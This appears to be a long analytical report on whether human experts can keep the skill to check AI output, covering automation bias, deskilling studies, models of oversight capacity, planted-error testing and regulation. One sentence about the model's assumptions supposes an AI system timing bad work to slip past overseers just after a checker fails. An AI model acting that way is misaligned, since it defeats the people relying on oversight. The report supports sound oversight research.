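How well the remaining experts can check AI depends partly on which tasks AI takes from them. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two American office jobs that computers seemed likely to eliminate. About 40 years ago, accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled statements, while inventory clerks examined stock, kept records and worked out prices. Since then, accounting clerks' pay has risen by 39 percent and their number has fallen by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' pay has fallen by 13 percent and their number has grown by 175 percent.

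Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic but left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who could earned more. Scanners and stock-management systems took over the tracking and pricing calculations that inventory clerks had needed training to do. That left mostly counting and stocking, which many more people could do.

Two jobs are weak evidence, and online shopping would have created warehouse work whichever tasks the scanners took over. Autor and Thompson's analysis of 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018 is better evidence. They measured the expertise each task required by how specialized the words in its description were. When an occupation's tasks became more expert by one standard deviation, pay rose by 18 percent. Employment tended to fall in those occupations and to grow in occupations that came to need less expertise.

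The number of people in a profession and the number who can find errors can move in opposite directions. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 contract lawyers can notice that a liability clause is missing. If AI takes over the simple contracts, the profession might shrink to 900 lawyers, of whom 95 percent, or 855, can notice the omission. If AI takes over the difficult drafting instead, the profession might grow to 1,500 people, of whom only 40 percent, or 600, can notice it.

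In some professions the simpler jobs are easier to automate. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) reports German estimates that existing technology could do all the core tasks of tax clerks, compared with 80 percent for certified tax assistants, 62 percent for tax advisers and 57 percent for auditors. If automation follows that order, the people left in German tax offices will be more expert on average. In translation, by contrast, AI took over the drafting and left many translators to correct the results.

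Autor and Thompson measure what a job requires, which may differ from what the people in it can do. An accounting clerk whose job now consists of difficult reconciliations may still approve whatever the software proposes. Somebody has to test people to find out whether they can catch errors.

### Three reasons an expert misses an error

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish three problems that can lead to a missed error. Suppose a lawyer approves an AI-drafted contract with a dangerous clause in it. The lawyer may have lost the skill to recognize such a clause, even with plenty of time and no AI. Or the lawyer would have caught it when working alone, but checked less carefully because the AI had flagged nothing, which is automation bias. Or the lawyer may be skilled and suspicious but have lost awareness of the situation, not knowing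 what the other side has been promised because AI has handled the negotiation for three weeks. More drafting practice would help with the first problem but do little for the third.

Breast screening provides some of the clearest evidence of automation bias. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, asked 20 experienced readers to judge 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer. The readers had software that marks suspicious areas, but the researchers had chosen cases in which it failed on 20 of the 30 cancers. These readers found 52 percent of the cancers, while another 19 who saw the same images without the software's marks found 68 percent. When the software had marked nothing on a cancer case, readers with the software found 21 percent of the cancers and those without it found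 46 percent.

The readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or noticed something odd but been reassured by the lack of a mark. Some didn't realize how badly the software was doing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five found its marks more useful than in an earlier trial because fewer were distracting, even though the software was missing far more cancers.

Alberdi and colleagues added the second group only after the first group's results surprised them, so they could not assign readers at random. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on any mammogram. Excluding those six, readers with the software still found only 33 percent of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54 percent for readers without it.

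More recent experiments had similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes one in which ten British screening readers judged the same 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. In another, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice that they believed came from a new AI product. When the advice was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers.

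Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough to protect experts from its errors. In a randomized trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

In all these experiments, the AI was wrong much more often than tools in normal use are. If it made fewer errors, people would get less bad advice, but they could also trust it more. The experiments are therefore of little use for estimating how many errors people miss at work because of automation bias.

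### Whether practising experts lose skill

Evidence of lost skill has to come from work done without AI. The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer), among other problems. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

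Four Polish centres began to use AI routinely in late 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the change. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 procedures.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall. A doctor told The Hospitalist that his own rate could vary at random by 8 percent or more in such a small dataset, but random variation is less of a problem when 19 doctors are taken together. Sánchez reports that the margin of error for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

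A more serious objection is that other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the centres randomly chose which later examinations would use AI. That prevents doctors from keeping the easier patients for one method, but the patients examined before AI arrived could still have differed from those examined after.

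Doctors may also have moved their attention elsewhere. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". With AI used to detect growths, a doctor might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

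A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in polyp detection after doctors used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. Less experienced doctors did so in 31.9 percent before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse after AI was removed than at the start.

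Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a habit of waiting for prompts better than a loss of skill. But AI hadn't improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so perhaps they never relied on it. The margin of error also allows for a true fall in the Norwegians' rate from 28 to about 23 percent.

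Even a temporary habit could be harmful if the AI fails without warning, because the first patients would get a worse examination.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Gan and Gan summarize simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots who rely on automation retain their physical control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of performance on a manual landing approach than total experience. This study is observational, so pilots who practise more may also differ in other ways.

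A review of research on unused skills found that people lose cognitive skills and those that demand accuracy faster than physical ones. Reading contracts, code or accounts for errors is almost entirely cognitive, so the fact that pilots kept their manual flying skills is little reassurance.

### Whether beginners acquire the skill

People who learn with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a set of tools for programs that do several things at once, which none of the developers had used before. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

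InfoQ (2026) reports average quiz scores of 50 percent for the group that used AI and 67 percent for the group that didn't. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill most useful for checking AI-written code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them this skill.

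How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% |
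| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions. The session took about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from coding agents, which require less thought about what to ask.

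In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also reports that, once the AI was gone, people who had asked for its help performed worse. Here too, participants had chosen whether to ask.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 users of a programming practice site, explains that one programmer may use AI in place of practice and another alongside it. The two can produce the same output with AI while differing in what they have learned, so an employer who sees only their ordinary work would struggle to notice the difference. A test without AI can help to reveal it.

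### How a better checker can weaken its users

Gan and Gan model an organisation in which people and an automated checker both look for errors. Their main result is that a better checker can leave the people less able to cope when it fails, even if nobody is careless.

The model treats each source of evidence as a quantity that adds to the others:

d′² = b + K + G

Here b is what a person without special training would notice, K is the experts' skill and G is the checker's contribution. Their total determines d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone can tell faulty work from sound work. If the organisation tolerates false alarms on 5 percent of sound work, it finds a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

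Each additional piece of evidence usually helps less than the one before. If b is 0.25, as in Gan and Gan's example, experts with no checker find about 120 more errors in every 1,000 when their skill rises from 2 to 3. With a weak checker (G = 2.25), the same improvement helps them find about 75 more. With a strong one (G = 16), it helps them find only one more, because the checker and the experts were already catching nearly everything.

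Maintaining skill costs money, because people have to do some work by hand that AI could do faster. When an automated checker improves, that spending brings the organisation less benefit as long as the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice and training, and skill gradually fades without being replaced.

Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. The table shows what happens when each checker fails after a long period of working well. Each organisation starts rebuilding skill as soon as its checker fails.

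| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

When the strongest checker first fails, people find 21.5 percent of errors, not much more than the 12.6 percent that people without special training would find. But over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest. The strongest checker is a reasonable choice if the aim is to keep total errors low, but a poor one if a single missed error during a failure could be disastrous.

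These organisations pay for all the harm their errors cause. An organisation that pays for only 30 percent has less reason to maintain skill. With the middle checker, it finds 23 percent of errors at the first failure instead of 50 percent.

A promise to retrain people after a failure doesn't protect the work that arrives before the training takes effect. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training counts. If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 over the next three periods. To have 1 left in the last of them, it must start with

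1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

The reserve grows quickly with the length of training. If training takes eight periods, the organisation needs about 2.1 times the required skill (1 / 0.9⁷). It can hold a smaller reserve if trainees already in the pipeline will qualify in time, if it can bring in outside experts, or if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice. It may also be able to stop the work until the checker is running again.

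### What the result depends on

All these figures come from a simulation with invented values. Nobody has measured a 10 percent loss of checking skill per period in a real profession, and Gan and Gan say the evidence from medicine and aviation does not isolate the process they describe.

The most important assumption is that people and the checker supply separate evidence, so one can stand in for the other. But some tools need an expert to interpret them, and if a better tool makes expert skill more valuable, the organisation has a reason to keep more of it. People and the checker might also miss the same errors, in which case their evidence can't simply be added together.

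If the organisation accepts false alarms on more than about 2.3 percent of sound work, the value of human skill always falls as the checker improves. Under a stricter limit on false alarms, the value may not fall while the checker is weak, but it still falls once the checker alone would find at least half the errors.

Another assumption of the model is that people make full use of a working checker, which the mammography experiments make doubtful. In the model, rebuilding starts only when the organisation realizes that the checker has failed. If the checker fails to recognize a new type of error and nobody notices, people go on trusting it and the rebuilding doesn't begin.

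Finally, in the model, errors are no more common during a failure than at other times. In practice, a system change that disables the checker could also introduce errors. An AI system trying to get bad work past its overseers would have the best chance just after the checker fails, when people are least prepared. A fixed minimum level of skill would limit this risk, provided people have the skill to find the type of error involved.

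### How to test for lost skill

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that ordinary company records show how people use the skills they have, but much less about whether they are forming new ones. A direct test is to plant known errors in work and count how many of them people find without the AI tool. The procedure here builds on the one Gan and Gan propose.

The organisation first chooses the errors that matter most, such as a missing liability clause or a program that gives strangers access to customer data. It then collects work that independent experts have verified and plants one error in half of the items. Some items should be unfamiliar, because checkers are more likely to fail on those. All the items have to be new for each test, or checkers will remember the answers.

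Experts then review the cases without AI, in the time they would normally have. Giving them unlimited time on some cases helps separate a lack of skill from a lack of time. Someone has to check that they don't use AI. In an early version of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions reduced this only to about 25 percent.

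It is essential to count false alarms, since anyone can find every error by rejecting everything. Suppose a lawyer reviews 100 faulty contracts and 100 sound ones, finds 70 of the errors and wrongly rejects five sound contracts. A year later, the lawyer finds 75 errors but wrongly rejects 15 sound contracts. The detection rate has risen, but skill has probably fallen. The calculation uses

d′ = z(share of errors found) − z(share of sound work rejected)

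where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The lawyer's d′ falls from 2.17 to 1.71. With only five false alarms, the lawyer would now find about 53 of the errors.

The same adjustment narrows the gap in cancers found in the 2004 mammography study. Readers with software wrongly recalled 10 percent of the healthy women, and readers without it 14 percent. If the readers without software had also wrongly recalled 10 percent, they would have found roughly 60 percent of the cancers instead of 68. About half the gap may therefore reflect a greater reluctance among readers with software to recall anyone, although the difference in false alarms was small enough to be due to chance.

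Accepting more false alarms can also help in an emergency. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker finds 21.5 percent of errors at the first failure, but 50.6 percent if it tolerates false alarms on 20 percent of sound work. The increase comes from its people sending more work back for a second look, with no change in their skill.

One test is too imprecise to show whether one person has declined slightly. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, someone who would find 50 percent of errors on average could easily get a score that suggests 31 or 69 percent. The lawyer's apparent decline could therefore be chance. If the average of ten lawyers fell by the same amount, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

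Testing experts only on work done without AI would miss automation bias. Some cases should therefore include the AI tool's output, and in some of those the tool should have missed the planted error or flagged something harmless. Having experts take over a job that AI has been running for some time can test their awareness of the situation. The table shows how to interpret the results.

| Result | Likely problem |
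|---|---|
| People find fewer errors without AI than they used to, even with plenty of time | Lost skill |
| They find errors without AI, but miss the same kind when the tool flags nothing | Automation bias |
| They find errors in a complete case file, but miss them when they take over a job from AI | Lost awareness of the situation |
| They find errors with unlimited time, but miss them at normal speed | Too little time |

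The organisation should also test the tool alone on the same cases. If its d′² has fallen since the last test, the tool may no longer work properly on current cases. If people using the tool do much worse than the tool's score and their unaided score would predict, they may be ignoring its good advice, following its bad advice, or just noticing the same things it does.

The first test should take place before the AI arrives, and later ones perhaps once or twice a year. If a group's d′², after subtracting what an untrained person would score, falls from 4.00 to 3.24 over two years with almost no practice, the annual loss is 10 percent. That rate can replace the invented one in the reserve calculation. The organisation also has to record how much people actually practise. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but government auditors found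 three years later that the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so.

A fall in scores after AI arrives could have another cause, as in the Polish study. A large organisation can test for this by introducing the tool to teams at different times, in random order. If skill declines in each team after it gets the tool, but not in teams still waiting for it, the tool is probably the cause.

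Planted errors measure only how well people find the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. People may also be more alert when they know they are being tested. Alberdi and colleagues cite a comparison in which radiologists' accuracy on test images had little connection with their accuracy in the clinic. Planting errors in everyday work without warning would give a more realistic result, but someone would have to keep a list of them and remove every one before the work reached a client or patient.

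## Comparing the checkers available with the checking required

How much AI output a profession can check depends on how many experts it has, how many of them can find errors, how long they spend checking and how fast they work:

checking capacity = L × c × h × v

L is the number of experts, and c is the share of them who can check to the required standard. Each of those who can spends h hours a year checking and can check v outputs an hour while still finding the required share of errors. Tests with planted errors measure c and v, and time records give h.

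Suppose there are 10,000 lawyers, and 80 percent of them can find at least 70 percent of the errors in an AI-drafted contract in two hours. If each of these lawyers spends 250 hours a year on checking, at half a contract per hour, their capacity is 10,000 × 0.8 × 250 × 0.5, or 1 million contracts a year.

Capacity depends heavily on the standard. If a regulator wanted lawyers to find 90 percent of errors, some would need more time and others could not do it however long they took. If only 40 percent of lawyers could meet the new standard, and each contract took them four hours, capacity would fall to 250,000 contracts.

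### More experts, but no more attention per contract

The amount of work that needs checking also depends on headcount. With output per expert at A, total output is A × L. If a share n of that output needs checking, the share of it that experts can check is

(L × c × h × v) / (n × A × L) = (c × h × v) / (n × A)

When demand is elastic, a profession gains experts because it sells more work, and the extra work takes up all the attention that the extra experts bring.

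The table shows what happens to the 10,000 lawyers when AI doubles output per lawyer from 100 contracts a year to 200. Every contract needs checking, lawyers' time is the only cost, and clients get the whole saving. Each lawyer works 1,600 hours a year, and those who can check contracts still spend 250 of those hours doing so.

| | Before AI | Elastic demand (ε = 1.5) | Inelastic demand (ε = 0.3) |
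|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 10,000 | 14,142 | 6,156 |
| Contracts a year | 1,000,000 | 2,828,000 | 1,231,000 |
| Contracts they can check | 1,000,000 | 1,414,000 | 616,000 |
| Share checked | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Contracts left unchecked | 0 | 1,414,000 | 616,000 |
| Lawyers' working hours per contract | 16 | 8 | 8 |

One profession has grown by 41 percent and the other has shrunk by 38 percent, but both check half their contracts. The growing profession sends out more than twice as many unchecked contracts, so it probably does more harm in total, even though each client faces the same risk.

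Lawyers could still check every contract if AI reduced their other work enough. Before AI, each contract took two hours of checking and 14 hours of drafting and other work. Lawyers now have eight hours for each contract. If the other work still takes seven hours, only one is left for checking. If AI cuts the other work to six hours, lawyers can check as thoroughly as before.

If the lawyers who can check did nothing else, they could check 640 contracts a year for every lawyer in the profession. Once output per lawyer rises more than 6.4-fold, full checking to this standard is impossible at any elasticity. That threshold is lower if AI also completes contracts that no lawyer is responsible for.

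Elasticity can still affect the share of contracts checked indirectly, by changing who is in the profession. Suppose only half of the 4,142 extra lawyers can check to the standard. The share of lawyers able to check then falls from 80 to 71 percent, and the share of contracts checked falls from 50 to about 45 percent. If the shrinking profession keeps its best people, so that 90 percent of those who remain can check, it can check 56 percent of contracts.

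### What a larger profession can do

Headcount cancels out of the ratio of checkers available to checking required only when the checking grows in proportion to the profession's own output. When the work to be checked comes from outside the profession or is fixed in size, a larger profession can cover a larger share of it.

If a court ruling made a common clause invalid and lawyers had to re-examine 200,000 old contracts at two hours each, each able checker would have 35 hours of extra work in the larger profession and 81 in the smaller one. If instead a fault in the AI tool had affected every contract of the past year, each able checker would have 500 hours of extra work in either profession. A larger profession can therefore handle an emergency of a fixed size more easily, but has no advantage when a fault affects everything it produces.

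A larger profession can also train more people. If there is one training post for every ten lawyers, the larger profession has 1,414 posts and the smaller one has 616. This advantage disappears if AI takes over most of the juniors' work, since all the growth may then be in senior posts.

Independent second opinions are easier to find in the larger profession, particularly in narrow specialties. If one lawyer in 500 knows ship finance, there are 28 such lawyers in the larger profession and 12 in the smaller. If three-quarters of them work for firms with an interest in a given deal, seven are left in the larger profession and three in the smaller. If each lawyer finds 70 percent of errors, a second opinion raises the total to 91 percent, provided that the two don't tend to miss the same ones. But the second reading takes another two hours, and the larger profession has no more hours per contract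 than the smaller one.

Regulators and organisations that evaluate AI also recruit from the professions. Hiring 200 lawyers would take 1.8 percent of the able checkers from the larger profession and 4.1 percent from the smaller. A shortage of recruits can also affect the independence of regulators and evaluators. The World Economic Forum article argues that the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates, because few other people understand the technology well enough.

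### Checking that the law requires

Laws can create demand for overseers that does not depend on prices. The most far-reaching example is the EU's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign competent people to oversee them.

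Neither duty applies before December 2027. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 it had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so companies still have no official standard for how much human oversight is enough.

It is therefore hard to forecast how many overseers the Act will require. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, but sets no staffing level, time per case or detection rate. Gan and Gan point out that neither article specifies how overseers should keep their skills once AI does the routine work. An organisation might comply by adding oversight to its existing employees' duties without giving them more time.

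The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can exempt police and border authorities. If a company gets 1,000 matches a day and each person takes three minutes to check one, it needs 100 hours of checking a day, or about 17 people checking for six hours each. Twice as many matches would need twice as many people, because the law fixes the amount of human attention for each match, which elastic demand cannot do.

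Penalties can also make checking worthwhile. Cao contrasts legal practice, where courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that AI made up, with academic publishing, where reviewers face no comparable penalty. Suppose that 2 percent of AI-drafted court filings cite an invented case, a check costs $300 and finds 90 percent of them, and getting caught costs a law firm $5,000. Checking a filing then saves the firm $90 on average, less than the $300 it costs. If a fine raises the cost of getting caught to $50,000, the check saves $900. But if AI improves until only 0.2 percent of filings cite an invented case, the saving falls back to $90. Penalties would have to rise as errors became rarer to keep lawyers checking.

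### Auditors for AI developers

Other new rules require people to check the companies that build AI. Illinois passed the first American state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The audits are annual and begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). They apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

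The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of these models. An earlier version of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and from making the fee depend on the result. It gives auditors access to unredacted documents. Auditors must establish whether the company follows its published safety plan and the rest of the law, so they will examine its procedures more than its models' answers.

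Some audits may begin sooner. In December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

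The number of auditors needed is small compared with any profession. If ten developers each needed 20 auditors for three months a year, 50 full-time people could do the work. But few people have the skills. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that there are not enough of them to staff a strong system such as the one proposed in Massachusetts, where auditors would get access to models before their release. Training more could take longer than many people realise. Methods are a further difficulty, because AI systems are changing faster than the ways of evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

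Growth in the older professions will do little to relieve this shortage. A financial auditor knows how to gather evidence and stay independent, but would have to learn how AI models fail. Most people who already know this have skills that AI developers also want. An auditing firm therefore has to compete for staff with the companies it audits, and it cannot share staff with them without losing its independence.

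### Whether people will need to check less

All of this assumes that people keep checking the same share of AI output. An optimist could reply that AI will become so reliable, and so good at checking itself, that fewer and fewer experts will be needed. In the formula, n would fall. If output per expert doubles and nothing else changes, checking keeps up as long as the share of output that needs a person halves. If output per expert rises tenfold, that share has to fall to a tenth.

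In mathematics, it may fall that far. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones, and Lean certified the proof. Nobody had to read the proof to know that it was correct, though Scott Aaronson (2026), one of the two researchers who posed the problem, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have also gone through it and understood it.

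Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. This is usually much less work than checking the proof. If reading a long proof takes an expert 100 hours and examining the statement and its definitions takes five, one expert can check 20 times as many results. The same method can verify that a program meets a precise specification, but not that a contract protects a client, because nobody can write down everything the client needs in formal terms.

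Even a correct theorem can leave experts with a lot to work out. The same month, Anthropic published machine-checked results about lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption that should withstand quantum computers. One result was a new attack. Lean could confirm the proof but not show how the attack affected encryption in use. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack does not break the main American standards but will probably improve.

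### When AI is better than the person checking it

The optimist could also argue from medicine that a human check might make the result worse. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compares the company's diagnostic system with generalist physicians, who worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It reports that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 percent of the time and physicians 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 percent and 47 percent.

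The new study answers two objections to Microsoft's 2025 study, in which physicians averaged 20 percent. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the physicians in the 2025 study could not search for information or consult colleagues, and that all the cases were unusually difficult. In the new study, physicians had reference materials, and the gap was still large for the more typical cases.

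Suppose physicians review the system's answers to 100 of those emergency cases, and 20 of the answers are wrong. If they correct ten of the wrong answers but overturn more than ten of the 80 right ones (one in eight), the patients would have been better off without the review. A physician who is right less than half the time alone could easily overturn that many. Margondai and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments as evidence that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments used much simpler AI than today's, so they are little help in estimating how large the effect would be now.

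Having a generalist review every case may therefore be the wrong way to check diagnoses. But the system was still wrong in a fifth of the emergency cases, so there are many errors to catch. Specialists could concentrate on cases where the system is unsure or where a mistake would be most dangerous. That would require fewer but more skilled checkers. If n fell as a result, c might fall too, because fewer experts could meet the higher standard.

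### AI checking AI

A second AI system can look for the remaining errors quickly, cheaply and without fatigue, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it may miss the same errors as the first. They do not measure how often this happens. The two systems might have learned from similar data, or both might rely on the same incorrect reference material, a risk that Gan and Gan point out for a human reviewer and a second model.

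Even a small overlap between two systems' mistakes can greatly increase the number of errors that remain after checking. Suppose AI drafts 10,000 contracts with 1,000 errors, and a second system finds 90 percent of errors. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, 100 errors remain. But suppose 300 of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, and the second system misses them all. It finds 630 of the other 700, so 370 errors remain.

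Adding a third system with the same misunderstanding would only reduce the number from 370 to 307. A lawyer who finds half of the errors, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would reduce it to 185. A weak human checker can therefore help more than another strong AI checker. A third system with a different misunderstanding would do even better, so this is an argument for independent checkers, which need not be human.

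A lawyer may not need to read every contract. A random sample of 500 will contain about 15 of the shared errors, and a lawyer who reads it will find seven or eight. That should be enough to reveal the pattern, which the developers can then correct everywhere. Reading the sample takes 1,000 hours instead of 20,000. This is the best reason to expect the number of human checkers can grow more slowly than AI output.

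Sampling does not work for rare errors that could be disastrous. If one contract in 10,000 contains a clause that would bankrupt the client, a sample of 500 has a 5 percent chance of including it. Sampling also fails if the lawyer cannot tell that the clause is wrong.

### When nobody can tell yet

Some work can be judged right or wrong only years later. A clause that limits liability, for example, may look sound until a dispute reaches court. Catalini and colleagues observe that AI first became popular for tasks whose results people could judge in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. They expect a growing amount of longer work to fall into the "Runaway Risk Zone", where AI does the work cheaply but people cannot afford to verify it.

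Late feedback is a problem for AI checkers too. Microsoft could score its system because each case had a known diagnosis. A company that wants to score an AI contract checker on liability clauses has to wait for disputes to be resolved or ask experts how they would end. If it asks experts, it still needs human checkers.

Errors also accumulate in the meantime. If a faulty clause goes into every contract and is discovered after three years, it will be in 8.5 million contracts in the larger profession and 3.7 million in the smaller one. Records would help people find the cause, but Article 26 requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for a minimum of only six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, so an organisation may have deleted the relevant logs long before a dispute arises.

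### Correct papers that still need judges

Academic conferences show what happens to expert reviewers when AI makes the work they review much easier to produce. Computer science researchers publish many of their results at conferences, where volunteer experts decide which papers to accept. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, its public list for the 2027 edition, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, listed 1,665.

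STOC should be one of the easiest places to replace human checking, because its papers consist largely of proofs. But besides correctness, reviewers judge whether a result is new, whether it matters and whether other researchers can learn from it. A thousand correct theorems could include only a hundred that anyone would want to build on, and reviewers can't use Lean to pick those out. If reviewers spent the same total time, each paper would get less than half as much as before.

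The organisers have tried to limit the load and make authors do more of the work. The program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under their names, and an author has to explain each one in a video. Reviewers may use AI. The doubling may not be entirely due to AI, since the new rules could have attracted some authors and put off others, but the rules are mainly a response to AI.

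At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the number of reviewers grew faster than the number of papers, but there was a shortage of area chairs, the more experienced researchers who weigh conflicting reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Gan and Gan report that submissions rose by 60 percent between 2024 and 2025. The conference began requiring authors to review, and the number of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs rose by only 32 percent, and the average number of papers per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

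Having more reviewers did not ensure that anyone checked the details. Cao describes a report on 300 papers submitted to ICLR's 2026 conference, at least 50 of which cited sources that did not exist. Three to five experts had reviewed each of those 50 or more papers, and none had noticed. The 300 papers may not be typical. Looking up a reference takes no special skill, and software can do it, which would leave reviewers more time to judge whether a paper is worth publishing.

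## Choosing measures that keep enough checkers

Most ways to increase checking capacity are expensive, and each helps with only one cause of a shortage. If a profession has enough people but their skills have faded, funding more trainees will only add people who will later lose the same skills. Which measure to choose therefore depends on the headcount forecast and on skill tests of the people already in the job.

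### When employers train too few people

Where demand is elastic, a profession may need more experts than employers are willing to train, because the people they train can leave for a rival. A levy collects money from every firm into a fund that pays the firms that train. If a law firm loses £40,000 a year on each trainee and the fund covers that loss, the firm breaks even, while a rival that hires only lawyers trained elsewhere still has to pay in. Over eight years of training, each extra lawyer costs the fund £320,000.

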